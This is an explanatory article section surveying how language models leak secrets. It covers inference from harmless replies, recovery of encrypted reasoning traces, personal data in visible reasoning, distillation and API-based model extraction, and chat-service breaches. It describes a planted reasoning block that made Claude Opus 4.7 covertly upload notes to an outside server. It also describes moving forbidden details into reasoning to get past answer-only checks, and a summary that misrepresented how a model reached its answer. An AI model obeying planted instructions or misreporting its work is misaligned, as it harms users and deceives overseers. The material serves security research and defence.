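The models leaked more when the task gave them more freedom. A story involves many choices of setting, character and event, and the secret might influence any of them. The models leaked nothing in short jokes, largely because they kept telling the same ones. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. Of five models asked for five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 leaked clearly.

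The secrets were toy examples, and the evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests. The statistical test assumes that the 420 comparisons for each model are independent, but they reuse the same 15 stories. However, the effect also appeared with a second set of secrets, 15 ordinary nouns, for which four of the five main models scored between 60% and 70%. The effect seems to be real, though weaker when the secret is less distinctive.

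### Recovering a number from ordinary answers

Leakage can be measured more exactly when the secret is a number. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as a game called predicate inference. A challenger puts a secret in a model's context. An attacker sends a fixed number of requests from a permitted list, reads the replies and then answers a yes-or-no question about the context, called a predicate, such as whether the secret's first digit is 7. In the experiments with numbers, the permitted requests were harmless and did not mention the secret.

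The attacker first practises on the public version of the same model, giving it made-up secrets and collecting its replies to learn how they differ when the answer is yes and when it is no. In the real game, the attacker estimates how probable the observed replies would be under each answer and picks the answer that makes them more probable. In most of the experiments, a small language model trained on the practice replies made these estimates and chose among all ten digits at once.

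The researchers measured how much uncertainty remained afterwards. One bit is the uncertainty that a fair yes-or-no question settles. A random digit has ten equally likely values, so its uncertainty is

log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits

An attacker starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty about a two-digit secret and about 13.3 bits about a four-digit secret. The uncertainty stays the same if the attacker learns nothing and falls to zero if the attacker becomes certain of the right answer. For two-digit secrets, the best attack left 0.54 bits on Gemini 3.1 Pro but 6.62 bits, almost the full amount, on GPT-5.4 nano.

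All eight commercial models in the study refused all 160 direct requests for the secret. But the attacker used harmless answers to recover complete four-digit secrets 82% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.01% by chance. Two models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, leaked some information about shorter secrets, but the attacker never did better than chance against them at four digits or more. For eight-digit secrets, the attacker recovered at most 41% of the individual digits on any model.

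The figures of 82% and 44% are best cases for an attacker, since the researchers report the most successful combination of request and method for each model. The most revealing requests were for lists of random numbers of the same length as the secret, which are harmless but unusual things to ask an assistant for. Preparing the four-digit attack on Opus would cost about $5,000 in practice queries at August 2026 prices, although the attacker could then reuse it against any user of that model.

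Replies to more typical requests also leaked the secret, though less often. The researchers took 178 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and hid a digit in the context. They deleted every digit from the replies so that the model couldn't have revealed the secret by writing it. A program still identified the secret from the meaning of the remaining text 61% of the time on Opus, compared with 10% by chance. On GPT-5.4, reply length alone was enough to identify it 41% of the time. Each figure comes from only 80 test cases.

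### How a missing digit gives itself away

The researchers' explanation is suppression, meaning that a model told to protect a value writes it less often than it otherwise would. They measure it as

suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret ÷ how often it would appear by chance)

A score of 1 means the model never writes the secret, and 0 means it writes the secret as often as would happen by chance.

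Suppose a model is hiding one digit and an attacker asks it for 60 random digits. The model writes the hidden digit 2% of the time instead of 10%, so suppression is 0.8. Before seeing the list, the attacker gives each digit a 10% chance of being the secret. The list contains no 7.

If 7 is the secret, each digit in the list has a 98% chance of being something else, so a list with no 7 has probability 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.298. If 7 is not the secret, the probability is about 0.90⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0018. Bayes' rule combines these with the starting probabilities:

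(0.10 × 0.298) ÷ (0.10 × 0.298 + 0.90 × 0.0018) ≈ 0.95

The probability that the secret is 7 has risen from 10% to about 95%, although the model never wrote a 7. A list of only ten digits without a 7 would have raised it to about 21%. The example assumes that the model chooses each digit independently, but real models produce some numbers and orderings more often than others. The attacker can learn these patterns in the practice stage and allow for them.

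Several experiments support this explanation. When the context contained other numbers of the same length, the attacker recovered the protected one far more often than chance on four of six models but never did so on the other two. Across the eight models in the main experiment, those that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Most of that correlation came from the gap between leaky and resistant models. Opus suppressed slightly less than GPT-5.4 but leaked more, so suppression doesn't explain all the differences.

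Fairoze and colleagues also varied the wording of the secrecy instruction. Under a long, formal policy, the attacker identified 64% of the digits of a two-digit secret on Opus. Under a single short sentence, it identified about 5%, which is below chance. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. The researchers conclude that insisting more strongly on secrecy can make a value easier to recover. Part of the drop might instead have occurred because they trained the attack on only one wording and didn't retrain it for the others. But they found almost no suppression under the casual wordings, as their explanation predicts.

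### What the attacker has to know

The attacker must know how long the secret is, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. The attacker must also know which model the operator uses, or have a good guess, because a decoder trained on one model works only partly on another.

The researchers also assume that the operator has told the model to protect a particular value, because a general request for discretion gives the model no particular value to suppress. This held for Opus when the secret was an account PIN in a file that the model was told to treat as confidential as a whole, and the attacker did worse than chance. But the attacker still recovered 66% of the digits from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an operator can't rely on a general instruction to prevent the leak.

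Surrounding numbers also make a secret harder to recover. When experiments placed a four-digit secret among other numbers, the attacker recovered the whole secret at most about 2% of the time. That is still hundreds of times better than chance, but a much smaller threat than one would expect from the 82% figure. The secrets were also random, whereas people often choose dates as PINs, which might make them easier or harder to recover.

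Neither study tested a model newer than the spring of 2026, but their results give some reason to expect the problem to persist in later models. Holtzman and West found no detectable leakage in Llama models with 3 or 8 billion weights, but their reader was right 84% of the time for one with 70 billion. Fairoze and colleagues followed an open model, OLMo 3, through its training and found that leakage increased overall as developers taught it to follow instructions. They also found that more capable commercial models showed less variety in the numbers they wrote, but they treat this only as suggestive because removing either of two models from the comparison would make the result statistically insignificant.

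### Memories that shape an email

Many assistants keep notes about their users, called memories, and add them to the context to make answers more personal. Fairoze and colleagues tested whether someone reading an assistant's ordinary output could tell that a particular memory was in the context. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 everyday writing tasks along with random selections from one fictional user's memories, and trained a classifier on the results.

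The classifier reached an advantage of 0.319. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 0.058 when it searched the same outputs for places where Opus had stated the memory.

In one case, Opus wrote to a performance review committee to explain changes in the user's work. The email mentioned four days of leave for court appearances, and both methods detected that memory. The context also recorded that the user had read two books about adoption. The email mentioned neither adoption nor the books, but the classifier still detected that memory. A privacy check based only on the email's text would not have flagged the adoption memory.

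With an advantage of 0.319, the classifier still raised many false flags. It flagged about 64% of the memories that were present and about 32% of those that were absent. At a stricter threshold with 2.4% false alarms, the same rate as the text-reading judge, it found 14.0% of the memories that were present, while the judge found 8.2%. The classifier also needs a specific memory to test for. It might help an employer who already suspects that someone is planning to adopt, but it wouldn't produce a list of that person's secrets. The researchers tested only one user profile, so the figures could differ for other people.

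### Defending what has to stay in the context

Keeping a secret out of the context prevents both kinds of leak. The travel planner's developer could have stored the mapping key in the application, which would add it to each request after the model had asked for a route. The shop can set its refund limit in the payment software, which would then reject any larger refund. The application can check the user's permissions before it retrieves customer records, and then send the model only what the task requires. OWASP recommends enforcing such controls outside the model, where their behaviour is predictable and an auditor can check them.

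This doesn't help when the model needs the information for its task. An assistant that books medical appointments may have to know why the patient wants one. OWASP suggests having a separate system inspect the model's answers, which can catch a diagnosis copied into a message. But such a filter would not flag a list of random numbers that contains no 7.

Stopping that kind of leak would require the model's answers to be about equally probable whatever the secret was. Fairoze and colleagues think developers could train for this when the possible values are few and known, as with a short PIN, by teaching the model to write every value equally often. They don't know how to do it for secrets in ordinary language, because nobody can list all the possible values. Holtzman and West tried telling models to concentrate on a decoy word. This reduced recognition of the real secret to chance with Llama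 4, but it had less effect on the other models and almost none on Sonnet.

Operators can also restrict what the model can say. If the shop's assistant answers parcel questions by choosing from a fixed set of status messages, the staff note has few ways to influence the reply. Limiting how many answers a user can collect should also help, as the difference between 10 and 60 digits illustrates. Fairoze and colleagues didn't test limits of this kind, or measures like making all replies the same length.

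Choosing the wording of the secrecy instruction is harder, because a forceful instruction may reduce plain disclosure while making a protected number easier to infer, and a casual one may do the opposite. AREA makes the model respond more strongly to the secrecy instruction, so it could also make protected numbers easier to infer, but Yang and colleagues tested it only for leaks that resemble the prompt.

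## Hidden reasoning and model internals

Operators supply much of the confidential text in a model's context, but a model that reasons before answering adds some of its own. Its reasoning trace can contain thousands of words of attempts, corrections and notes on the rest of the context. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers at most a summary of the trace. They do this to keep competitors from training on the full text and to withhold material that the answer omits, such as a password the model came across while doing a task.

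Hiding the trace creates a practical problem when customers' software uses the model through an API, the developer's interface for other programs. The API often keeps no record of a conversation, so the customer's software resends the earlier messages with each request. A model halfway through a long task also needs its earlier reasoning. The developer could store the trace on its own servers, but this costs money, and some customers use a mode in which the developer retains nothing.

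All three companies instead encrypt the trace and send it to the customer. The customer's software keeps the encrypted block and returns it with the next request. The company's servers then decrypt it so the model can continue. Each block carries an authentication code, which lets the servers reject any block that has been altered.

### Blocks that worked in the wrong conversation

In May 2026 Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reported a weakness in this arrangement in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers rejected altered blocks but accepted intact blocks from other conversations, even those from a different customer's account. Green concluded that each company was probably using a single key for all its customers.

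In one of his tests, a model reasoned about a social security number, and the number then appeared unprompted in a new conversation on another account. But when he told the first model to keep something private, it mostly stayed private in later conversations. He suspected that someone could find a way around this, but he couldn't find one himself.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) showed that many encrypted blocks of reasoning from one model also worked with other models from the same company. Companies train their most capable models heavily against disclosing their reasoning, but their cheaper models often have weaker protection. The researchers gave a cheaper model a block from a more capable one and got it to write out the contents. They didn't have to break the encryption or overcome the capable model's training, and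 a company watching only for suspicious requests to its best model would have seen none.

The method worked on models from all three companies, though not on every model. In the researchers' July tests, no other Claude model could read traces from Claude Fable 5. The other Claude models in the comparison could read one another's traces, as could the Gemini models. The GPT-5.6 models could read traces from earlier GPT models.

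The authentication code proved that the company had produced a block and that nobody had changed it, but not which customer or conversation the block belonged to.

### Checking the recovered text

The researchers had no original traces to check their results against, so they compared lengths. Companies charge for reasoning tokens and report how many the model used. The researchers gave each model 120 competitive programming problems, recovered the traces and counted the tokens. In a shorter account under the same title, published by the security company Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues report a median ratio of recovered to reported tokens of 1.00 for all three companies. Between 82% and 89% of the traces came within 5% of the reported length. The recovered text was also about five times as long as the summaries customers normally receive.

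The length check is good evidence that the cheaper models were copying the traces. A summary would have been much shorter, and invented reasoning would be unlikely to match the reported length so often. But matching lengths don't prove that the wording was identical, so the check can't rule out small errors. Such errors would hardly matter in a page of mathematics, but one wrong character would make a copied password useless.

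### Secrets in published logs

Programmers often publish logs of their work with AI assistants so that others can study or reproduce it. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites for sharing code, models and data. They recovered text from 315,320 encrypted blocks and used a language model to search it for private information, finding 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials. The credentials from genuine user sessions included 33 passwords and 62 API keys, which let software use a service on someone's account.

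Private information appeared in only 0.3% of the blocks but in 4.9% of the sessions. Some of the personal data was fictional, because the collection included tests in which an assistant ran errands for an invented user. A language model did the labelling, so the totals probably include some mistakes.

People who published these logs could remove secrets from the text they could see, but not from the blocks. In a separate count of 704 items from genuine sessions, 64 did not appear in the visible conversation. The user may have deleted them before publishing, or the model may have drawn them from its stored memories of the user.

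Asking the assistant to remove secrets from a project could make things worse, because the model often went back through the conversation and listed those secrets in its hidden reasoning. The project could then look safe while the log contained a new copy of everything the user wanted to remove. The only safe option was to delete the encrypted blocks before sharing the log.

Panfilov and colleagues expect private logs to contain more secrets than public ones, since companies use assistants on sensitive work that they would never publish. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. An outsider would also need to obtain those logs.

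Because the blocks worked in any conversation, someone could also use them to insert instructions. The researchers planted a block in a saved research session that someone else might resume. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the work, it treated the planted text as its own earlier reasoning and uploaded its notes to an outside server after every change. The instruction did not appear in the visible conversation, so a reader would not have known why the uploads were happening.

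### Dangerous material behind a harmless answer

Developers train models to keep dangerous details out of their answers, but they are reluctant to train the reasoning in the same way. They read reasoning traces to catch misbehaviour, and a model penalised for what it writes there might learn to conceal its intentions. A trace may therefore contain material that the developer would block in an answer.

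Panfilov and colleagues report that this can happen even when the visible answer refuses a dangerous request. In the example they describe in detail, which is milder, they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about which cars are easy to steal but to tell them only what manufacturers should improve. The answer contained ordinary safety advice, but the recovered trace included vulnerable makes and how thieves start them.

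The theft method was already well known, so the capability gain was small. A single example can't show how often traces contain details that are hard to find elsewhere. But it does show a weakness in any safeguard that checks only the visible answer, because a user can get the model to put the forbidden part in its reasoning and recover it from there.

### Repairs and the companies' responses

The simplest fix Panfilov and colleagues propose is to include the customer's identity in the authenticated part of each block and reject the block if anyone else submits it. This would stop strangers from reading blocks in published logs, but a competitor could still recover traces it had generated through its own account.

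The researchers would therefore also tie each block to its conversation and to the block before it with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the underlying data changes. Someone trying to recover a trace would then need the whole conversation in the right order instead of a single block. But customers legitimately cut old messages to save money, try two continuations from the same point, or switch to a cheaper model partway through. A strict chain would break all of these uses, so the proposal allows branches and deletions.

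Storing traces on the company's servers would protect them more thoroughly, because the customer would receive only a random reference number, with nothing in it to decrypt. However, the company would have to store far more data, which the encrypted blocks were meant to avoid.

Better protection for new blocks does not protect those already in public logs. To protect those, a company has to retire the old keys and refuse every block made with them. Customers could then resume paused work only if the company checked who owned their blocks and reissued them.

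All three companies acknowledged the report, and by August the researchers could no longer reproduce their results. According to the Snyk account, the companies mostly fixed the flaw by tightening the checks on blocks, for example so that a block works only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it. The public record says less about what each company did:

| Company | Response to Green in May | Response to the later research |
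|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Saw no security implications, but might add a warning to its documentation | Acknowledged the report and said it was developing short-term measures |
| OpenAI | Said it could not reproduce his findings | Acknowledged the report but did not comment to the press |
| Google | Not among the companies he reported to | Acknowledged the report but did not comment to the press |

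The press responses come from Assodigitale's *Ricercatori estraggono il ragionamento nascosto dei modelli IA*. Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, stressed that the researchers had not obtained encryption keys, entered the company's infrastructure or taken personal data from its systems. That is consistent with the paper, which reports that the researchers found the secrets in logs published by users of all three companies' models, and could read them because the companies' servers accepted the blocks from other accounts.

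Google may have closed the flaw sooner than the others. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, used a variant of the method to recover traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, but found that Google had already patched Gemini.

Panfilov told the press that some traces can still be extracted. Better checks on the encrypted blocks control which model receives a trace, but that model still has to read it. As with a system prompt, the trace stays private only if the model does not repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" for this reason and advise customers never to rely on it to store secrets.

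Encryption also leaves the length of the trace visible. In another experiment, Green put a secret in a model's instructions and set a task that needed much more reasoning for one value of the secret than for the other. The visible answers were the same, but the size of the encrypted blocks, the reported token count and the response time each revealed the value. He tested this on eight binary digits, ten times each. Response time is the most worrying of these side channels, because an ordinary chat user can measure it without receiving a block. Tying blocks to a conversation wouldn't prevent this leak, because the information comes from how long the model works.

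Hiding the reasoning also harms honest users, because they have to trust the summary. In one recovered trace, Opus 4.8 stated the correct answer to a competition problem before trying to solve it. The summary described an orderly derivation, which would have misled a user checking whether the model had worked out the answer. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that companies could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of older models, so that more people could examine it.

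### Personal data in reasoning that users can see

Some systems show their reasoning in full, and users can ask most models to write out their steps in the answer. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (Ahrend, Eder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether visible reasoning makes a model more likely to repeat personal data that it has been told not to restate.

The researchers placed 11 types of invented personal details, ranging from names and job titles to credit card and social security numbers, in the context of six models. They then asked for the information either directly or with an instruction to give numbered reasoning steps followed by a final answer. They ran 100 tests of each type and counted a leak when the original detail reappeared in either the reasoning or the answer.

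| Model | Leak rate, plain request | Leak rate with visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×22B | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.5% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.8% | 93.6% |
| Claude Opus | 45.8% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 37.5% | 77.0% |
| OpenAI o3 | 16.8% | 63.7% |
| Average | 52.3% | 86.3% |

The models leaked more sensitive details less often. With visible reasoning, they leaked 98.3% of the least sensitive details, such as names and employers, and 55.0% of the credit card and social security numbers. But this protection was fragile, as Llama 3.3 leaked social security numbers in 4% of plain requests and in every request that demanded reasoning.

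The increase may not come entirely from the reasoning. The researchers designed the second request to draw out the data, and it imposed a fixed layout as well as asking for steps, so a model may have disclosed more because it was filling in a form. Both requests asked for the private details, so the rates don't show how often a model would volunteer them during ordinary work. The experiment is better evidence that asking for visible steps can lead a model to disclose data it was told to protect.

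Limiting the length of the reasoning is not a dependable remedy. Ahrend and colleagues found that allowing more reasoning increased leakage in some models and reduced it in others. They also tested four filters that look for personal data in the output:

- a set of rules that looks for patterns, such as the "@" in an email address
- a small classifier trained on examples with and without personal data
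- GLiNER2, a model that picks out names and similar details
- a separate language model acting as a judge.

No filter was best across all the models and reasoning lengths, so the researchers recommend combining them. The rules take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they had no patterns for names or job titles. The judge can use the surrounding text, but early versions sometimes gave long replies that risked repeating the data they were checking, so the researchers had to restrict it to a fixed reply format.

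A safety flag that Anthropic includes in its models' responses did not activate in any of 100 trials. OpenAI's o3 declined to show its reasoning in 35% of cases, which may partly explain its lower leak rate.

### What a trace is worth to a competitor

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a more capable model, the teacher. If the teacher's answer to a mathematics problem is "60", the student has only a couple of tokens to learn from. A reasoning trace might supply several thousand, which show how the teacher divided up the problem, found a mistake and corrected it.

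Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, measured the difference using open models, whose real reasoning traces they could record. They prompted the teacher model to write out its reasoning, then trained a seven-billion-parameter student model on the result. On mathematics and programming tests, this student scored on average 2.09 times as high as one trained on answers alone and 1.25 times as high as one trained on summaries. It reached 96.7% of the score of a student trained on the teacher's internal traces.

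By this measure, a competitor gains less from summaries than from full traces. But Lu and colleagues tested their student models right after distillation, and a serious competitor would probably keep training. The usual next step is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful methods more likely.

Javaheri and colleagues tested what happens after that step by training one student on full traces and another on summaries that a weak model had expanded into full-length reasoning. The expanded reasoning did not have to match the original trace. In their main comparison, the student trained on expanded summaries did worse at first, but the gap essentially disappeared after reinforcement learning. They found similar final results using summaries and recovered traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

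Their explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems the student can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them reliably. Approximate reasoning may be good enough to widen that range. If so, the summaries that companies already provide give away much of the training value of the full traces.

The student models in these experiments had at most three billion weights and worked only on mathematics. A company building a leading model would use a far larger student and would also want it to handle work such as long programming tasks, where summaries may omit more of what matters. The result still weakens the commercial case for hiding reasoning traces. It weakens the privacy case less, because a summary can leave out a password and still describe how the model solved the problem.

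Recovering traces would have been cheap while the flaw existed. Panfilov and colleagues estimated that decoding 10,000 long traces with Claude Haiku 4.5 would cost about $720, not counting the cost of generating them. A competitor could avoid the generation cost by using blocks that other customers had published. But Raymond (2026) points out in *AIの“秘密の思考”が抜き取られるおそれ 過去にログを公開した開発者は要注意* that the researchers did not show that anyone could use stolen traces to build a model equal to the best ones.

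### Allegations of distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that rival companies had been distilling its models on a large scale. According to Javaheri and colleagues' summary of the account, the attackers used multiple accounts in different locations, which made related requests hard to connect. Anthropic also described rivals using its models to grade their own models' attempts during reinforcement learning. Hiding reasoning traces would do little to prevent this, because the rivals need only the grades.

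DeepSeek was among the companies accused. It had faced similar allegations about its R1 model in early 2025, and its researchers rebutted them in a paper in *Nature* later that year. Anthropic's account remains a competitor's allegation, based on activity that Anthropic itself observed. In September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI, published an advisory that also accused China-based companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones. The advisory supports the general claim but doesn't establish what any particular company did.

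Panfilov and colleagues looked for signs of distillation in the models themselves. They began the reasoning of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the first 1% of a recovered Opus 4.8 trace and let Kimi continue. They then measured how many words and short phrases Kimi's visible answer shared with the opening of Opus's answer. On science and mathematics questions, the average overlap rose from 0.160 to 0.305, and overlap increased on 29 of the 30 questions overall. Inkling, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no comparable change.

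The researchers also swapped openings between Kimi and Inkling and found no significant effect, so Kimi doesn't simply copy the style of any text it receives. The result suggests distillation, but the researchers say it cannot establish it. Kimi could, for instance, have learned Claude's style from Claude's answers posted on the web. Moonshot had not replied to a request for comment when Assodigitale published its report.

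### How output probabilities revealed a model's size

A model's answers can also reveal details of how its developer built it. In the clearest case, from 2024, some APIs reported the probabilities that a model had assigned to possible next tokens, which customers used to judge how confident the model was. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that these probabilities also revealed the model's hidden dimension, the length of the list of numbers that represents the text at each position inside the model. Developers often keep this secret because it helps outsiders estimate a model's size and cost.

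In the last step before choosing a token, the model has a list of d numbers, h, where d is the hidden dimension. It multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights, W, to produce a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W × h

V might be 100,000 while d is only a few thousand. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same d columns of W, however varied the prompts. Suppose that a tiny model has four tokens and a hidden dimension of two, and that two prompts produce these scores:

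z₁ = (1, 0, 1, 2)

z₂ = (0, 1, 1, −1)

A third prompt produces (2, 3, 5, 1), which equals 2z₁ + 3z₂. Any further list of scores will also be a mixture of the first two, so the hidden dimension must be two. For a real model, the researchers collected more lists than the suspected dimension and calculated how many were independent. This number, called the rank, stops growing when it reaches the hidden dimension d.

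The APIs reported probabilities instead of raw scores, but the logarithm of each probability equals the token's score minus a constant that is the same for every token. Subtracting one token's log probability from all the others removes the constant. A greater obstacle was that the APIs listed only the few most likely tokens. Some APIs also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature meant for encouraging or banning particular words. By combining this feature with the reported probabilities over many requests, the researchers could work out the missing values.

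For less than $20, researchers found that two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the final table of weights for both, up to a change of coordinates that cannot be determined from the outputs. They found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo too, but did not publish it. This was not enough to run a copy of any of the models, because the final table is only a small part of a model.

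OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI stopped customers' adjustments from affecting the probabilities it reported, so the method could no longer combine the two. This made the method harder but did not rule it out, since Carlini and colleagues had also shown that adjustments alone could reveal the scores, though with many more requests.

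## Conversations and account data that reach the wrong person

Leaked conversations can expose users' medical questions or work documents, whereas leaked reasoning traces and model dimensions mostly expose the developer's secrets. Many leaks of users' information come from faults in the ordinary software around the model. Others happen when an assistant with access to someone's mail and files passes on more than it should.

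### Faults in storage and login systems

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own history. ChatGPT's servers kept account information in a cache, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying the main database for every request. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the fault to redis-py, the open-source software that connected the servers to the cache.

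The servers sent many requests over the same connection and read the replies in order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the next request received that reply instead. This mismatch usually caused an error, but if the reply was of the expected type, the server accepted it and showed one user's information to another.

Neowin's *Some ChatGPT Plus users may have had partial payment info leaked* quotes OpenAI as saying that a change it made at 1 a.m. Pacific time caused a spike in cancelled requests. The data at risk included subscribers' names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. According to PhoneArena's *OpenAI admits that a bug allowed ChatGPT to leak*, this affected 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that the number of subscribers whose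 data was actually seen by someone else was "extremely low".

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, sent the maintainers of redis-py a patch that fixed the bug, and notified the affected users. A more general protection is to check that data returned from a cache belongs to the user who requested it, which would catch the same mistake whatever its cause.

Two much larger exposures in 2026 came from storage that the operators had misconfigured. Chat & Ask AI, a phone app with more than 50 million users, passes their messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but stores the conversations itself. Fox News reported that a security researcher who goes by Harry had found a configuration error in the app's database, which ran on Google's Firebase platform. The error let outsiders easily gain the access of an authenticated user. Harry said he could reach about 300 million messages from more than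 25 million people, including questions about suicide and making drugs.

To confirm the scale, the researcher says he analysed just over one million messages from about 60,000 users. The 300 million figure is the number of messages that anyone who found the error could have read, and neither figure is a count of messages that criminals took.

The second operator, 302.ai, sells access to many companies' models through one service. It had left a storage bucket in Microsoft's cloud open to the public. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the bucket held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes. Most of that volume was images, video and audio, much of it probably AI-generated. The more sensitive files were about 144,000 chat logs, a few of which contained birth dates and home addresses. Some logs came from a customer-service chatbot run by a maker of sex dolls,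 whose customers may never have heard of 302.ai.

Cybernews' researchers discovered the bucket on 2 August 2026, told the company on 11 August and found the bucket closed on 8 September. The files were open for up to 37 days after the discovery and for an unknown time before it. The researchers have no evidence that anyone malicious downloaded the files, but outsiders would be unlikely to have such evidence. The best evidence would be 302.ai's own access logs, if the company kept them.

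An operator can repair this kind of fault quickly, by changing the settings so that the storage rejects requests without the right credentials.

Many people who run models on their own computers make similar mistakes. Hou, Han and colleagues (*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, 2025) used a search engine for internet-connected devices to look for 15 common programs for running or using models. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 publicly reachable services. Nearly half used Ollama, which by default accepts commands without a login. Some of the services were probably public on purpose and many may have held no conversations, so the total is not a count of leaks.

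A login system can also expose conversations that the operator has stored correctly. OpenAI's community forum runs on software from another company, Discourse, and people can sign in with their OpenAI accounts. In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron found a flaw in the software and used it to get into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of some forum users. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that they could have read those users' conversations and reached email and Slack accounts connected to ChatGPT. Some of the accounts belonged to OpenAI employees.

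The researchers hoped to show OpenAI the gaps in its security and get access to one of its less restricted cyber models. They had used Claude Opus 4.8 to find the flaw but could not exploit it until Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that night. The project took less than three days. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three researchers, estimated that it would have taken him two to three months alone.

In other cases it is unclear whether a leak occurred. *URGENT*, a report on the bug-bounty site Bugcrowd, describes how Adam Uzonyi, who runs a programming school, received detailed information from ChatGPT that had not come from his account or his uploads. He was paid $2,000 for reporting it, which shows that the report was taken seriously but doesn't establish where the information came from. The report raises the possibility that data crossed between customers on shared servers, but a model can also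 invent a convincing record.

### Shared conversations and search engines

ChatGPT users can create a public link to a conversation. Anyone with the link can read the conversation and pass it on, according to Estado de Minas' *Um simples link compartilhado escondia um risco no ChatGPT* (2026). The link does not expire, and the user cannot limit it to particular accounts.

In 2025 OpenAI added a checkbox that let search engines list a shared conversation. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*, people then found evaluations of job applicants, confessions of crimes and private software code through Google. A screenshot published by the software developer Simon Willison shows that the box was unticked by default, so each of these users had ticked it. Many apparently thought that only people they sent the link to would find it.

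OpenAI intended the public to be able to find these conversations, so this was not strictly a leak, but the users had not understood what they were agreeing to. OpenAI accepted this when it removed the option on 31 July 2025, saying the feature gave people too many opportunities to share things by accident.

OpenAI also asked search engines to remove the conversations they had already listed, but that doesn't remove copies held elsewhere. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records that a researcher found more than 143,000 chatbot conversations on Archive.org in 2025, including some from Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. It also has an entry from July 2026 about people using Google to find publicly shared Claude artifacts, which are documents and small programs made with Claude.

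*Chatbot Confessions* (2026) used a language model to look for private information in 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Copilot and Google's Gemini. The model identified privacy risks in 8,131 of them, or about 8%. The figure depends on the model's judgement, and it can't be applied to private conversations, since people presumably share the ones they think are harmless.

A link can also reach outsiders without the user sending it to anyone. Many websites include trackers, which are pieces of code that tell advertising and analytics companies which pages a visitor opens. Researchers at IMDEA Networks in Madrid reported that some AI assistants' websites sent these companies the web addresses of users' conversations. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner argues that the report is more dramatic than its evidence warrants. An address exposes a conversation only if an outsider can open it, and ndurner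 finds that this could apply only to Grok and some configurations of Perplexity. The IMDEA researchers say they have no evidence that trackers read any conversations.

### A shared link that exposed the reader

In October 2026 researchers at the security company Parameter showed that an attacker could use a shared link to read a ChatGPT user's private conversations, including ones the user had never shared. The attacker would prepare a conversation, share it in the normal way and get the user to open the link while logged in to ChatGPT.

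ChatGPT can preview a web page inside a conversation. The preview can contain any code, so ChatGPT runs it in a frame with a separate web address. The browser treats the frame as a different site and blocks it from accessing the reader's account. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* describes how this protection failed. The prepared conversation also contained an interactive graph, which loaded a library called MathLive into the main ChatGPT page. MathLive's on-screen formula keyboard accepted messages from other frames without checking their source.

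Those messages could include web code, so the preview could pass code through the keyboard to the main page, where the browser treated it as part of ChatGPT. According to Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026), the code could then list the reader's conversations, open them and send extracts to another server. It could also take actions from the reader's account. The first version of the attack required the reader to click on the preview, but in a later version opening the link was enough.

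Parameter reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 October, and the web version of ChatGPT blocked the attack from 26 October. Parameter published its findings two days later. On 31 October MathLive released a version whose keyboard accepts messages only from its own site, unless a developer allows others. Any other website that used the library the same way could have had a similar weakness.

Parameter tested the attack only on accounts it controlled and found no evidence that anyone had used it against real users. menow.fr's *ChatGPT : un lien piégé pouvait exposer des conversations privées* points out that reviewing one's own shared links, as some coverage recommended, would not have helped. Checking the web address wouldn't have helped either, because the link led to ChatGPT. Estado de Minas suggests opening unfamiliar links in a private browser window without logging in, which would have worked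 because the code would have had no account to read.

### What the size and timing of encrypted replies reveal

As with reasoning traces, encrypting a chat reply hides its content but usually not its length. Chat services send a reply in pieces while the model is still writing it, and the usual encryption adds a fixed number of bytes, C, to each piece:

size of encrypted piece = size of original piece + C

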